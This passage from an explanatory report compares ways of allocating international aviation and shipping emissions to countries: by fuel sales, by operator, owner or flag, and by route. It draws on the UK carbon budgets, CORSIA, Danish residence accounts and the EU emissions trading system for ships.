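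| Country B | 3,150 | 6,300 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Both countries | 6,300 | 6,300 | 31.6 | 32.0 |

Country A's inventory would show a complete success in both cases, but the ship's emissions have not changed and the aircraft's have gone up by about half a tonne. If country B has no commitment that covers its bunker sales, the tax has also moved the emissions to a place where no target limits them.

Data on fuel sales would show the shift but not its cause. The aviation figures the secretariat used to illustrate Option 3 would not have shown even the shift, because they came from ICAO estimates of the fuel for each flight, based on its scheduled duration and aircraft type. These estimates give the fuel that departing flights need, which can differ from what airlines buy at the airport.

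### The EU's minimum for refuelling at its airports

The European Union directly limits tankering by aircraft. Its 2023 ReFuelEU Aviation regulation requires suppliers to blend a rising share of sustainable fuel into the fuel they deliver at EU airports. Sustainable fuel is expensive, so this gives airlines a reason to fill up elsewhere. Since 2025, airlines have therefore had to load, at each EU airport the regulation covers, at least 90 per cent of the fuel their flights from that airport need over the year. They may load less where fuel safety rules require it.

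If this rule covered the airport in country A, the airline in the example would have to load at least 4.5 of the 5 tonnes there on average. Country A's allocation could then fall only from 15.8 to 14.2 tonnes of CO2 per round trip, however high the tax. The requirement applies to the yearly total, so the airline could still tanker on some flights if it loaded more in country A on others.

The rule sets a minimum but no maximum, so an airline can still load enough fuel for the return flight when fuel is cheaper in the EU than at a non-EU destination. Under Option 3, the EU country would then count the emissions from both legs. The rule would still make Option 3 more accurate for aviation, because fuel sales at an EU airport could not fall far below what departing flights burn.

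A similar rule for ships would be harder to write. Almost every airliner refuels between long flights, but a ship may call at several ports without refuelling, so a minimum purchase at each port would often force it to buy fuel it did not need.

### The United Kingdom's carbon budgets

A country can also include bunker emissions in its own targets without waiting for an international agreement. The United Kingdom has done this, although it has not committed to counting them by fuel sales.

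The UK limits its emissions through carbon budgets, which are legally binding five-year caps on greenhouse gases. Under section 30 of the *Climate Change Act 2008*, emissions from international aviation and shipping do not count as UK emissions unless ministers make regulations to include them. The Act gave ministers until the end of 2012 to make such regulations or explain to Parliament why they had not. Governments left these emissions out of the first five budgets but set tighter limits on everything else to leave room for them.

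The sixth budget is the first to include the UK's share. The limits below are from the government's list, *Carbon Budgets*.

| Carbon budget | Years | Limit (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | Average per year | International aviation and shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 2028–2032 | 1,725 | 345 | Left out, with room allowed for them |
| Sixth | 2033–2037 | 965 | 193 | Included |
| Seventh | 2038–2042 | 535 | 107 | Included |

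The UK currently estimates its share as Option 3 would. Its national inventory counts fuel that aircraft and ships load at UK airports and ports, whether the operator is British or foreign, according to the technical annex to the government's *Carbon budget and growth delivery plan* (2025). On this basis, the UK's share was 39.5 million tonnes in 2023, which adds about 10 per cent to the 384.9 million tonnes from all other sources.

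That percentage has grown because other emissions have fallen. The same annex puts the UK's base-year emissions, broadly those of 1990, at 813 million tonnes without international aviation and shipping and 837 million with them. International aviation and shipping therefore accounted for about 24 million tonnes, or 3 per cent of the total, and their share had risen to 9 per cent by 2023. If their emissions stayed at the 2023 level, they would use up about a fifth of the sixth budget and more than a third of the seventh.

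Including these emissions makes the UK's progress look slower. In the Climate Change Committee's recommended pathway, UK emissions in 2040 are 87 per cent below 1990 with international aviation and shipping and 90 per cent below without them. The committee does not expect the aviation sector to eliminate its emissions by 2050. It would make the sector pay for about 60 per cent of the engineered removals the UK needs that year, such as capturing CO2 from the air with machines.

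The UK's commitments under the Paris Agreement still exclude international aviation and shipping. In 2035, the government will therefore have to meet both an international target that excludes these emissions and a domestic budget that includes them.

For budgets that include these emissions, the government also plans to count the offset credits that UK airlines buy under CORSIA for flights departing from the UK, if the credits are of high enough quality. If the UK also keeps counting emissions by fuel sales, a foreign airline that refuels at Heathrow will add to the UK's emissions, but its credits will not reduce them under this plan.

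When only the UK uses Option 3, tankering can also leave emissions out of every national total. Suppose shipping companies buy a million tonnes of fuel in Rotterdam that they used to buy in British ports. Measured by fuel sales, UK emissions fall by about 3.15 million tonnes. If every country used Option 3, the Dutch national total would rise by the same amount. With only the UK using it, the Netherlands reports those emissions separately under bunkers, outside its national total.

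### The legal position in 2026

The UK government laid draft regulations before Parliament on 14 April 2026, and the House of Lords debated them on 29 June. The regulations bring the UK's share of international aviation and shipping emissions into the sixth carbon budget, all later budgets and the 2050 net-zero target. The minister told the Lords that they do not make the targets stricter or impose new requirements on either industry (Hansard, *Climate Change Act 2008 (International Aviation and International Shipping) Regulations 2026*, 2026). *Carbon Budgets*, as updated in July 2026, cites the regulations as part of the legal basis for the sixth budget.

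The regulations do not define how to calculate the UK's share. An opposition speaker said the government was "putting the cart before the horse", and Lord Moynihan expressed regret at the omission in an amendment. The minister replied that the method should be able to develop alongside international reporting practice until the sixth budget begins in 2033. The Secretary of State will choose the method before presenting the first annual statement of emissions for that period, according to Hansard.

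The *Climate Change Act 2008* leaves ministers a good deal of freedom over allocation. It requires the amounts to be consistent with international reporting practice, which currently means allocating by fuel sales. But it also lets ministers count emissions from carrying passengers or goods to or from the UK as British, which is closer to Options 5 and 6.

The minister referred those who wanted an answer sooner to two paragraphs of the technical annex as the government's working assumption. They describe an aviation model of emissions from flights that depart from UK airports, and a shipping model based on ships' activity instead of fuel sales. According to the annex, future official projections will use the activity-based approach for international shipping too.

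The annex gives no reason for the change, but fuel sales are probably a poor measure of the shipping that serves the UK, because ships bound for British ports can easily refuel in the Netherlands or Belgium. If the government keeps to its working assumption, the UK will already be counting these emissions by journey when they are first included in a carbon budget.

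## Allocation to the country of the operator, owner or flag

Option 4 allocates emissions to the country of the company or the country where the ship or aircraft is registered, regardless of where it travels or loads its fuel. A shipping company therefore cannot move emissions to another country by refuelling at a different port, as it can under Option 3. But a ship can have ties to several countries at once, and its owner can change most of those ties.

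### Three rules in one option

The UNFCCC secretariat put three rules under this number because all of them depend on who owns or runs the craft:

- The nationality of the transporting company: the country where the company is based counts the emissions. For shipping, the secretariat took this to mean the company that owns the ship.
- The country of registration: this is the country whose register lists the ship or aircraft. For a ship it is the flag state.
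- The country of the operator: this is where the company that runs the craft is based.

When an airline flies its own aircraft, all three rules usually give the same answer, but they can give different answers when the aircraft is leased. For the Singapore airline that flies an Irish-registered aircraft from Los Angeles to Auckland, the rule based on registration assigns the flight to Ireland, and the other two assign it to Singapore.

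The countries of the operator, owner and flag differ more often for ships than for aircraft. Suppose a Greek company owns a container ship registered in Liberia. A firm in Cyprus manages the ship, which includes hiring the crew and arranging repairs. A Danish container line charters it and pays for the fuel. The ship sails between China and Brazil and burns 10,000 tonnes of fuel in a year, emitting about 31,500 tonnes of CO2.

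| Rule | What decides | Country that counts the 31,500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality of the transporting company | Where the owner is based | Greece |
| Country of registration | The ship's flag | Liberia |
| Country of the operator, meaning the manager | Where the manager is based | Cyprus |
| Country of the operator, meaning the charterer | Where the charterer is based | Denmark |

China and Brazil, whose trade the ship carries, count nothing.

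The third rule appears twice because "operator" has no single meaning in shipping. The secretariat described ships "operated by a ship-management company". The Danish Energy Agency uses a broader definition in *Metode for emnet International transport i Danmarks Globale Klimapåvirkning* (2025). It counts a ship as Danish-operated if a Danish shipping company operates it for any length of time, whatever its flag or owner. If the Danish line in the example chartered the ship for only half the year, Denmark would count roughly 15,750 tonnes and the next charterer's country would count the rest.

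"Owner" is also ambiguous. Shipowners often hold each ship through a separate company, which may be registered in the flag state, so the Greek ship's registered owner could be Liberian. Statisticians therefore try to record the beneficial owner, meaning whoever controls the ship and profits from it. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a set of statistics from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, leaves ships under 1,000 gross tons out of its ownership figures because their beneficial owners are not always known.

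### Registered in one country, owned in another

Some countries run open registers, which accept ships whose owners have no other connection with the country. Owners may choose one for its lower fees and taxes or its looser rules on crews. Critics call the flags of these countries "flags of convenience".

The secretariat's 1996 note contains two lists of 19 countries and territories, one showing their shares of deadweight tonnage (the weight a ship can carry) by registration and the other by ownership. The lists are three years apart, so small differences between them mean little.

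| Country | Share of world cargo fleet registered there, 1995 (%) | Share of world cargo fleet owned there, 1992 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | 15.0 | Not listed |
| Liberia | 13.5 | Not listed |
| Greece | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Cyprus | 5.6 | Not listed |
| Norway | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| Japan | 3.9 | 13.3 |
| United States | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| United Kingdom | Not listed | 3.5 |

The choice between flag and ownership would have mattered a great deal in 1996, when only Annex I Parties had the stricter commitments. Annex I Parties on the two lists owned about 60 per cent of the world's tonnage, but only about 21 per cent was on their registers. Another 27 per cent was registered in places the secretariat listed as non-Parties, chiefly Liberia and Cyprus. A flag rule would therefore have assigned most of shipping's emissions to countries with no target.

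Many ships are still registered outside their owner's country. According to UNCTAD, at the start of 2026 ships registered in Liberia could carry 447 million tonnes, those in Panama 350 million and those in the Marshall Islands 318 million, together about 45 per cent of the world fleet's capacity of 2.5 billion tonnes. The three largest owning countries were Greece with 397 million tonnes, China with 377 million and Japan with 243 million, together about 41 per cent. The Greek newspaper To Vima reported that only 562 of the 5,124 ships Greek owners controlled in January 2025 flew the Greek flag.

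If emissions were proportional to tonnage, a flag rule would assign Liberia about 18 per cent of shipping's emissions. That would be about 160 million tonnes based on the ICCT's estimate for 2023, many times what the country emits on land.

### What a home government could do

The main argument for Option 4 is that a government has authority over its own companies wherever they do business. The UNFCCC secretariat thought an airline's home country might be well placed to use standards, taxes or levies to cut the airline's fuel use worldwide. If Greece required its shipowners to fit more efficient engines, the ship in the example would burn less fuel between China and Brazil, and under the ownership rule the whole reduction would count in Greece's national total. A country that sells fuel has no comparable influence under Option 3.

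The data have improved since 1996. Airlines already kept records of the fuel they loaded. For ships, the secretariat suggested using the oil record book, which MARPOL requires on board, and expected that many countries would have to improve their data collection. Since 2019, every ship of at least 5,000 gross tons has had to report its yearly fuel use by type, the distance it sailed and its hours at sea to an IMO database. Energistyrelsen notes that reports to IMO and the EU define a ship's nationality by its flag. The registration rule would therefore be fairly easy to apply to large ships today, but it is probably the rule that gives a government the least control over fuel use.

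The secretariat was much more doubtful about this kind of allocation for ships than for airlines. It wrote that flag states earn some income from their registers but often have little direct responsibility for how the ships operate. It thought a manager's country was too far removed from the ship's finances and maintenance, and from the data. Only allocation by the company's nationality seemed to give a government incentives and means to reduce emissions, and even then the secretariat expected national action to have limited effect.

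The large open registers can perform well in other respects. The International Chamber of Shipping rates flag states on 19 criteria, including port inspection results and the conventions they have ratified. In its 2025–2026 table, Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas each had at most one potential negative indicator, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). A state can do well on these criteria without influencing how fast a ship sails or how much fuel it burns.

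### How companies could avoid it

A flag state that tried to reduce its allocated emissions could lose the ships instead. Suppose Liberia charged 50 dollars per tonne of CO2. The ship in the example would owe about 1.6 million dollars a year, and its owner could avoid the charge by registering it in Panama, which would probably cost far less. Liberia's national total would fall by 31,500 tonnes and Panama's would rise by the same amount, but the ship would operate as before. The effect resembles tankering, except that the owner re-registers the ship only once and it carries no extra fuel.

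Ships already move between registers for other reasons. *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, by the shipping institute ISL, reports that Panama's registered tonnage fell by 3.9 per cent from 2024 to 2025, while Liberia's grew by 6.1 per cent and Malta's by 7.6 per cent. Sanctions have added to the movement. *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World*, a summary of UNCTAD's figures for January 2025, describes a surge in "flag-hopping" and in the shadow fleet, the ships that carry sanctioned cargo while hiding who owns them. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) says that IMO's legal committee is preparing voluntary guidelines on registration, partly to deal with ships that are fraudulently registered. Under a flag rule, the emissions of such ships might not be counted in any country's total.

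Moving a company is harder than changing a flag, but it can shift far more emissions between countries at once. The UNFCCC secretariat warned that the link between airlines, aircraft and countries would become harder to identify as airlines merged, moved their base or changed their leases. If two airlines from different countries merge and keep one head office, all the emissions of one airline could be reallocated to the other's country.

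A government that acts alone may also put its own companies at a disadvantage. If Germany taxed only German airlines on their fuel, Lufthansa would pay the tax on flights from Frankfurt to Singapore and Singapore Airlines would not. Passengers who switched to the cheaper airline would move emissions from Germany's total to Singapore's. The secretariat noted that such measures could create inequities among Parties without an international agreement.

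Another objection is that a company's home country may have little to do with the transport. The secretariat pointed out that Greek and Norwegian ships rarely call at home because they mostly carry goods between other countries. Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom import and export large quantities in foreign ships. An ownership rule would assign Greece the emissions from much of these three countries' trade, although Greece does at least earn the owners' profits.

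Allocating aviation emissions to the airline's country often gives a result close to that of Option 3, allocation by fuel sales, because a national airline tends to load much of its fuel at home and foreign airlines load fuel there too. In ICAO's estimates for 1993, British airlines loaded 6.66 million tonnes of fuel worldwide, and all airlines together loaded 7.04 million tonnes in the United Kingdom. The exceptions were mostly countries whose airlines were large or small relative to the traffic at their airports. New Zealand's airlines loaded 1.14 million tonnes, against 0.78 million loaded by all airlines in New Zealand. Airlines from the United Arab Emirates loaded 0.30 million, against 1.38 million loaded in the country, so allocation by airline would have assigned the Emirates less than a quarter of the emissions that allocation by fuel sales would have.

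### CORSIA: one state for every airline

Under the CORSIA offsetting scheme, a government must check each airline's emissions report and enforce the rules, so ICAO had to assign each airline to a state. ICAO's *Annex 16 Environmental Protection Volume IV* (2023) makes the assignment in two steps, each with a fallback if the first test fails.

The first step links the flight to an operator:

1. If the flight plan contains a three-letter ICAO designator, the flight belongs to the airline that holds that code.
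2. If the flight plan contains the aircraft's registration mark instead, the flight belongs to the operator whose air operator certificate lists the aircraft. This certificate is a state's permission to run commercial flights.
3. If neither test identifies an operator, the flight belongs to the aircraft's owner.

The second step links the operator to a state:

1. An operator with a designator belongs to the state that requested the code from ICAO.
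2. An operator without one belongs to the state that issued its air operator certificate.
3. An operator with neither belongs to the state where it is legally registered, or where the person lives if the operator is an individual.

Emissions from the flight from Los Angeles to Auckland are allocated to Singapore because of the airline's designator, regardless of the aircraft's Irish registration. The designator also settles most questions about leasing. If one airline hires an aircraft and crew from another, the emissions are allocated according to which airline's code is on the flight plan.

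The rules also limit how quickly an airline can change states. If it moves without setting up a new company, the new state takes over only at the start of the next three-year compliance period. An airline can treat a subsidiary as part of itself only if it wholly owns the subsidiary, both are registered in the same state and that state agrees.

ICAO's *CORSIA Aeroplane Operator to State Attributions* (2023) listed 653 operators from 132 states by December 2023. It also gives the test used to attribute each operator to a state, such as the designator for Air Albania and the operator certificate for Air Algérie. States write the tests into their own law, as the United Kingdom did in the *Air Navigation (Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation) Order 2021* (2021).

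CORSIA therefore shows that governments can agree on one home state for almost every airline. They may have found this easier because the choice of state has few consequences. The home state has to approve the airline's compliance and cannot hand enforcement to another state, but the airline's emissions do not count toward that state's national total. The choice of home state also does not affect how much the airline has to offset.

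### Emissions accounts that follow residence

Many countries also publish air emissions accounts, which count the emissions of resident companies and people wherever they occur. The accounts are designed to match gross domestic product (GDP), which measures what those companies and people produce. If a resident airline earns money abroad, its income counts in the country's GDP and its emissions count in the country's air emissions account. Statistics Austria's *Air emissions accounts* contrasts this with the national inventory, which covers emissions on the country's territory whoever causes them. EU countries have had to submit air emissions accounts to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, since 2013.

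The two totals differ, so statisticians publish a table that leads from one to the other. In Statistics Denmark's *Bridge table (CO2-equivalents) by bridging items and type of emission* (2025), the calculation is

*T* = *R* − (*S* + *P* + *V*) − *D*

*R* is the emissions of all Danish residents and companies, and *T* is the territorial total under the UNFCCC method. *S*, *P* and *V* are the emissions of Danish-operated ships, planes and road vehicles abroad. *D* covers other differences due to transport and cross-border trade.

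Companies that belong to more than one country need a special rule. Energistyrelsen explains that the Danish accounts include two-sevenths of the activity of SAS, the Scandinavian airline. CORSIA does not divide airlines this way, since it assigns an airline with one designator entirely to one state.

### Denmark's ships

The operator rule would have roughly doubled Denmark's national total in 2022, because Denmark is a small country with a very large shipping industry. Danish-operated ships that refuelled abroad emitted 39 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent that year, according to *Danmarks globale klimapåvirkning* (2025), the Danish Energy Agency's yearly report on the country's climate impact abroad. Denmark's territory emitted around 40 million tonnes. The shipping figure excludes emissions from any international fuel that Danish-operated ships loaded in Denmark.

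The operator rule would assign Denmark about 15 times as much as Option 3, the fuel-sale rule. Maritime Danmark's *Skibsfart belaster miljøregnskab med 5 %*, an older news report on a Danish environmental study, put the emissions of international shipping from Danish ports at 2.6 million tonnes of CO2 a year, which would add about 5 per cent to the national total. The UNFCCC secretariat's figure for marine fuel delivered in Denmark in 1992 is similar, at 2.7 million tonnes, and the Danish Energy Agency says that emissions from such fuel have been fairly steady since 2010.

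The residence principle also changes how Denmark compares with other EU countries. In Eurostat's *Greenhouse gas emission accounts* (2026), Denmark is among the four EU countries with the highest emissions per person in 2024. It has the highest emissions per hour worked, at 18.2 kilograms compared with an EU average of 7.4. Transport and storage produce more than half of its total. Eurostat attributes the high emissions per person to companies resident in Denmark that carry freight worldwide.

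Norway's shipowners also emit mostly abroad. The Norwegian Shipowners' Association (2026) reports that its fleet emitted 24.7 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2025, of which only 1.6 million were in Norway. In 2024 the fleet emitted 28.7 million tonnes, equal to 61 per cent of Norway's national emissions (TradeWinds, 2025). A landlocked country can also have a large share of emissions under this option. Danish Shipping, the Danish shipowners' association, lists Switzerland as the sixth-largest shipping nation, ahead of Denmark in ninth place. MSC, the world's largest container line, is based in Geneva. In the secretariat's figures for 1992, marine fuel delivered in Switzerland produced only 52,000 tonnes of CO2.

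Denmark's 39 million tonnes was a marked fall from 2021. Energistyrelsen attributes the fall to changes in Danish companies' market share, mainly in container shipping. In its methods note, the agency assumes that world demand for transport is the same whether Danish or foreign companies supply it. If a Danish line loses a contract to a Swiss one with similar ships, Option 4 allocates fewer emissions to Denmark and more to Switzerland, while the world's emissions stay the same. A government could therefore come closer to meeting an emissions target because its companies had lost business.

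The figure is also less exact than a count of fuel sales, because Statistics Denmark estimates the quantity of fuel by dividing companies' reported fuel spending by a price. If a company spent 600 million dollars, a price of 600 dollars per tonne implies 1 million tonnes of fuel and 3.15 million tonnes of CO2, while a price of 500 dollars per tonne implies 1.2 million tonnes of fuel and 3.78 million tonnes of CO2.

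Much of Denmark's total may depend on one company. Maersk, the Danish container line, reported direct emissions of about 34 million tonnes in 2025, according to GreenTech Lead's *Maersk Steps up Net-Zero Transition with Dual-Fuel Fleet Expansion*. That figure is not directly comparable with the Danish accounts, which exclude ships that Danish-owned subsidiaries operate from other countries. Under Option 4, this exclusion would allow a Danish company to remove ships from Denmark's total by transferring them to a subsidiary in Singapore.

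*Told mere end ophæver effekt af manglende CO2-afgift på skibsfart* (2025), by the free-market Danish think tank CEPOS, argues that Denmark, as the home state, has no effective means of influencing emissions from ships in international traffic that rarely call at Danish ports. This is probably too strong, since Denmark can tax and regulate companies based there. But if it imposed a high enough cost on them alone, they could move the business abroad, and Denmark would lose the jobs and tax revenue along with the emissions.

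## Allocation to the countries of departure and destination

Option 5 allocates emissions according to the route an aircraft or ship takes. Adding a stop changes the allocation, but refuelling elsewhere or changing the flag does not.

### Three ways to divide a journey

The UNFCCC secretariat described three versions of this option. The country of departure could count all the emissions from a journey, the country of destination could count them all, or the two could share them. The secretariat did not specify the shares, but an equal split is the simplest choice.

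Many ships and some aircraft stop several times, so the calculation has to go leg by leg, where a leg is the trip from one stop to the next. Let *D* be a year's emissions on all international legs that leave a country, and *R* the emissions on all those that arrive there. If *s* is the share that goes to the country of departure, the country's allocation is

*s* × *D* + (1 − *s*) × *R*

The country of departure counts all of a leg's emissions if *s* is 1 and none if *s* is 0. Each leg starts in one country and ends in another, so the allocations add up to the world total as long as every country uses the same *s*. If France counted departures and Brazil counted arrivals, both would count the emissions of a flight from Paris to São Paulo in full, and neither would count those of the flight back.

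Suppose a ship burns 1,000 tonnes of fuel between country A and country B and emits about 3,150 tonnes of CO2. On its next voyage, it burns 900 tonnes before stopping at a port in country C, then the last 100 tonnes between there and country B.

| Tonnes of CO2 | Country A | Country C | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct voyage, all to departure | 3,150 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct voyage, all to destination | 0 | 0 | 3,150 |
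| Direct voyage, half to each | 1,575 | 0 | 1,575 |
| With a stop, all to departure | 2,835 | 315 | 0 |
| With a stop, all to destination | 0 | 2,835 | 315 |
| With a stop, half to each | 1,417.5 | 1,575 | 157.5 |

If the countries at either end of a leg split its emissions equally, country C counts half of the voyage's emissions wherever on the route the ship stops, because it is at one end of both legs. Country B's allocation drops by 90 per cent, although the ship emits as much as before and may bring country B almost the same cargo.

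The allocation therefore depends heavily on what counts as a stop. Many ships call at Singapore only for fuel. If a refuelling stop ended one leg and began another, Singapore would be allocated half the emissions from each leg, and Option 5 would share much of the problem with Option 3. The secretariat did not settle whether refuelling stops count.

The choice between the three versions matters less than the table suggests, because most ships and aircraft make return trips. If the ship sails directly both ways and burns 1,000 tonnes of fuel each way, each country counts 3,150 tonnes of CO2 under every version. The versions give different results when one direction takes more fuel. If a tanker burned 1,000 tonnes carrying oil from Saudi Arabia to Japan and 800 tonnes returning empty, Saudi Arabia would count 3,150 tonnes of CO2 by departure, 2,520 by destination and 2,835 with equal shares.

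### Working out the fuel for each leg

In 1996 the secretariat wrote that a method for this calculation still had to be developed. Countries would have to share information and divide each ship's or aircraft's fuel by departure and destination. The secretariat thought this might be feasible for long journeys but much more complex for ships making several short stops. For example, a ship that refuels once and then calls at six ports has one fuel receipt for six legs. The secretariat also objected that the option would not account for a ship's speed.

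Ship tracking has removed much of this difficulty. Large ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity, position and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which was meant to prevent collisions. Analysts use the signals to estimate fuel use in four steps:

1. They reconstruct the route and the port calls from the positions.
2. They look up the ship's engine power and design speed in a register.
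3. They estimate the power in use at each moment from the speed. Power rises roughly with the cube of speed.
4. They multiply the power by the time and by the engine's fuel use per kilowatt-hour, then add fuel for generators and boilers.

For example, a ship that needs 20,000 kilowatts of engine power at 20 knots needs about 10,240 at 16 knots, because 0.8 cubed is 0.512. At 16 knots, an engine that uses 180 grams of fuel per kilowatt-hour burns about 44 tonnes of fuel and emits about 139 tonnes of CO2 a day. The International Council on Clean Transportation's global estimate for 2023 comes from this kind of calculation.

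Cubing the speed also magnifies errors. AIS gives a ship's speed over the ground, but its fuel use depends on its speed through the water. If a ship moves through the water at 16 knots with a 1-knot current behind it, AIS shows 17 knots, and the fuel estimate is about 20 per cent too high. In rough weather or with a fouled hull, the ship burns more fuel than the formula predicts. Some of these errors cancel out over a year and a large fleet, so a country's total should be more reliable than the figure for one voyage.

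Ships' fuel reports provide a check on emissions estimates. The EU ETS Observatory, which Spain's state ports authority set up to examine threats to Spanish ports, rebuilds container routes from AIS data and calibrates its emissions estimates with data that ships report to the EU. Its *Summary of Report 2* (2026) describes a simpler indicator, a ship's container capacity multiplied by the distance it sails, as strongly correlated with reported CO2. A strong correlation is enough to show which ports are gaining traffic, but it is weaker evidence that the estimate for any single ship is right. A government would want evidence that the estimate is right before accepting it in its national total.

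Aircraft also broadcast their positions, but not their weight, which affects how much fuel they burn. Governments could largely do without tracking aircraft, since airlines already report their emissions by country pair under CORSIA, and it would be simple to apply the formula to those reports.

### The EU's reporting and trading rules for ships

The European Union has come closest to putting Option 5 into practice. Since 2018, ships above 5,000 gross tons have had to report their emissions on voyages to, from and between ports in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The shipping company submits a monitoring plan for each ship, and an accredited verifier checks the yearly emissions report. The ship must then hold a document of compliance, which port inspectors can ask to see.

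The European Commission (2026) gives reported totals of 46.8 million tonnes of fuel and 144.9 million tonnes of CO2 for about 12,700 ships in 2024. That is 3.10 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of fuel, slightly below the secretariat's 3.15, probably because some ships burn liquefied natural gas.

Since January 2024 the companies have also had to buy and surrender allowances under the EU's emissions trading system (ETS). For ships, the system covers all emissions in EU ports and on voyages between them, and half the emissions on voyages between an EU port and a non-EU port. The European Commission's *Monitoring of the implementation of Directive 2003/87/EC in relation to maritime transport* (2025) explains that this leaves other countries to decide how to treat the remaining half. If they all charged for their half in the same way, companies would pay for every voyage exactly once.

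The EU phased in the duty over three years. The table shows the duty for the direct voyage in the example, assuming that country B is in the EU, country A is outside it, and an allowance costs 80 euros.

| Year of the voyage | Share of covered emissions to pay for (%) | Allowances for the voyage | Cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40 | 630 | 50,400 |
| 2025 | 70 | 1,102.5 | 88,200 |
| 2026 onwards | 100 | 1,575 | 126,000 |

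Companies surrender the allowances in the following year, so they will first surrender the full amount in 2027. From 2026 the system also covers methane and nitrous oxide.

Voyages to and from ports outside the European Economic Area produced 70.6 per cent of the CO2 that ships reported for 2024, or about 102 million tonnes. Half of those emissions plus all the other reported emissions comes to about 94 million tonnes. This is roughly what the ETS covers before the phase-in and some exemptions, and roughly what Option 5 with equal shares would have allocated to the area's countries for these ships.

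The same calculation for 2023 gives about 86 million tonnes. Attacks on ships in the Red Sea had forced many of them to sail around Africa instead of through the Suez Canal, and container ships' emissions rose by 46 per cent. European trade had little to do with the overall increase, since the weight of goods passing through EU ports fell by 0.2 per cent. Option 5 would have allocated several million extra tonnes to European countries because of a conflict they did not control.

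Compliance has been high so far. By the legal deadline in 2025, companies had surrendered more than 99 per cent of the allowances they owed for 2024, and only 2 per cent of the ships that port inspectors checked that year lacked a valid document of compliance. Companies were less punctual with their emissions reports, although the Commission's punctuality score for these reports rose from 52 to 69 per cent despite an earlier deadline.

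The secretariat expected Option 5 to leave little room for national policies to affect ships' emissions. This now seems too pessimistic, at least for a large group of countries acting together, because the ETS applies to any ship that uses their ports, whatever its flag. The scheme's effect on emissions is less clear. Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026) put the fall in maritime emissions in 2025 at around 3 per cent, based on data reported by April, but one year's change could have many causes.

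### A charge on companies leaves national totals alone

The ETS divides voyages much as Option 5 would, but it places the obligation on the shipping company rather than the country. Option 5 would add 1,575 tonnes to country B's national total, and the government would then have to cut those emissions or others to meet its target. Under the ETS, the shipping company surrenders 1,575 allowances, while country B still reports its bunker fuel separately from its national total.

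By default, the shipowner has to pay. According to DEHSt, the German emissions trading authority, another company such as the ship's manager takes over the duty only if it has agreed to and can prove the agreement. Each company answers to an authority in one member state, but, as with airlines under CORSIA, that state does not count the emissions.

Option 5 would also reverse a government's interest in an extra stop. Under the ETS, if ships from Asia call at Felixstowe before Rotterdam, the EU loses revenue and Dutch ports may lose business. Under Option 5, the same stop would reduce the Dutch national total and increase the British one, so the Netherlands might welcome it and the United Kingdom would have reason to object.

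The EU's plan to extend the ETS to more departing flights resembles the version of Option 5 that counts departures. An earlier, related attempt by the EU to charge foreign airlines caused a long dispute.

### The rule against token stops

A stop outside the EU can save a company most of the charge. If country C in the example is a non-EU country near country B, the company pays for only half of the last leg's emissions, or 157.5 allowances. In 2026 the stop would save it about 113,000 euros, less the port fees and the cost of the delay. The sums are larger for the biggest container ships. The EU ETS Observatory estimates that a ship carrying 20,000 standard containers from Singapore to Rotterdam around Africa uses fuel worth 1.6 million euros and must surrender allowances worth 476,000 euros.

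EU law has two defences against this. First, a stop counts as a port call only if the ship loads or unloads cargo, or passengers get on or off. Stopping only for fuel therefore saves nothing. Second, container ships cannot use certain nearby ports to start or end a voyage for the purposes of the ETS. The Commission lists such a port if it meets three conditions:

- it is outside the EU but less than 300 nautical miles from an EU port
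- transhipment, the transfer of containers from one ship to another, makes up more than 65 per cent of its container traffic
- its country has no equivalent carbon charge

The list contains East Port Said in Egypt and Tanger Med in Morocco, which together handle around 70 per cent of transhipment in the non-EU Mediterranean. If a ship sails from Singapore to Rotterdam with a stop at Tangier, the shipping company still pays for half of the emissions from the whole journey, as Container News' *Sea Intelligence* explains.

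The ETS list is likely to grow. The Commission published a draft update in July 2026. In October, a committee of member states approved adding two more Egyptian ports, Abu Qir and Damietta, to a parallel list for the EU's rules on ship fuels (Europalov's *Bærekraftig drivstoff for maritim transport* (2026)).

### Have ships changed their routes?

The Commission's first study, which covered the period up to September 2024, found no general evidence of added stops or of transhipment moving out of the EU. But it found that the share of voyages from the United States to the EU with a stop in the United Kingdom rose from 30 per cent in 2023 to 34 per cent in 2024. At the time, companies had to pay for only 40 per cent of covered emissions, so they had less reason to change their routes than they do now.

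The Observatory, using data up to March 2026, finds much more avoidance. On its measure of capacity times distance, the British share of long-distance container shipping in northern Europe rose from 16 per cent in 2022 to 34 per cent in 2026.

In 2023, for example, one service's ships entered and left northern Europe through Rotterdam, calling at Hamburg and Felixstowe in between. By 2025 they called at the same ports but left for Asia from Felixstowe, so the long voyage back no longer began in the EU. If that voyage emits 10,000 tonnes of CO2, the company saves 5,000 allowances, minus those it needs for the short leg to Felixstowe. Under Option 5 with equal shares, 5,000 tonnes would move from the Dutch total to the British one.

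The British Ports Association disputes this explanation and argues that investment brought the extra traffic, according to *UK ports challenge EU carbon leakage claims* (Strong, 2026). About 85 per cent of the growth in British container volumes in 2025 was in London, where a new £350 million berth had opened in late 2024. The ports of Rotterdam, Antwerp-Bruges and Hamburg also grew.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. The Observatory's indicator rises when a ship visits Felixstowe last instead of in the middle of its European stops, even if it loads no more containers there. The British share can therefore rise without Britain taking cargo from the continent, so growth in Rotterdam's cargo does not disprove the change of route. The Observatory is less convincing when it dismisses better port facilities as a cause. It argues that the recent British investments show the ports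 were not previously suited to the largest ships, but making them suitable would attract such ships.

The Observatory also fitted a statistical model to 250 container services, of which 102 had changed their routes. The cost of ETS allowances accounted for 76 per cent of the model's explanatory weight and fuel costs for the rest. This suggests that allowance costs influenced the route changes, but both costs rise with distance, and the diversion around Africa increased them while also forcing companies to redraw their networks. Shipping alliances were changing during this period too. The Observatory also has an interest in the result, because Spanish ports compete with ports outside the EU.

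### Splitting a route between two ships

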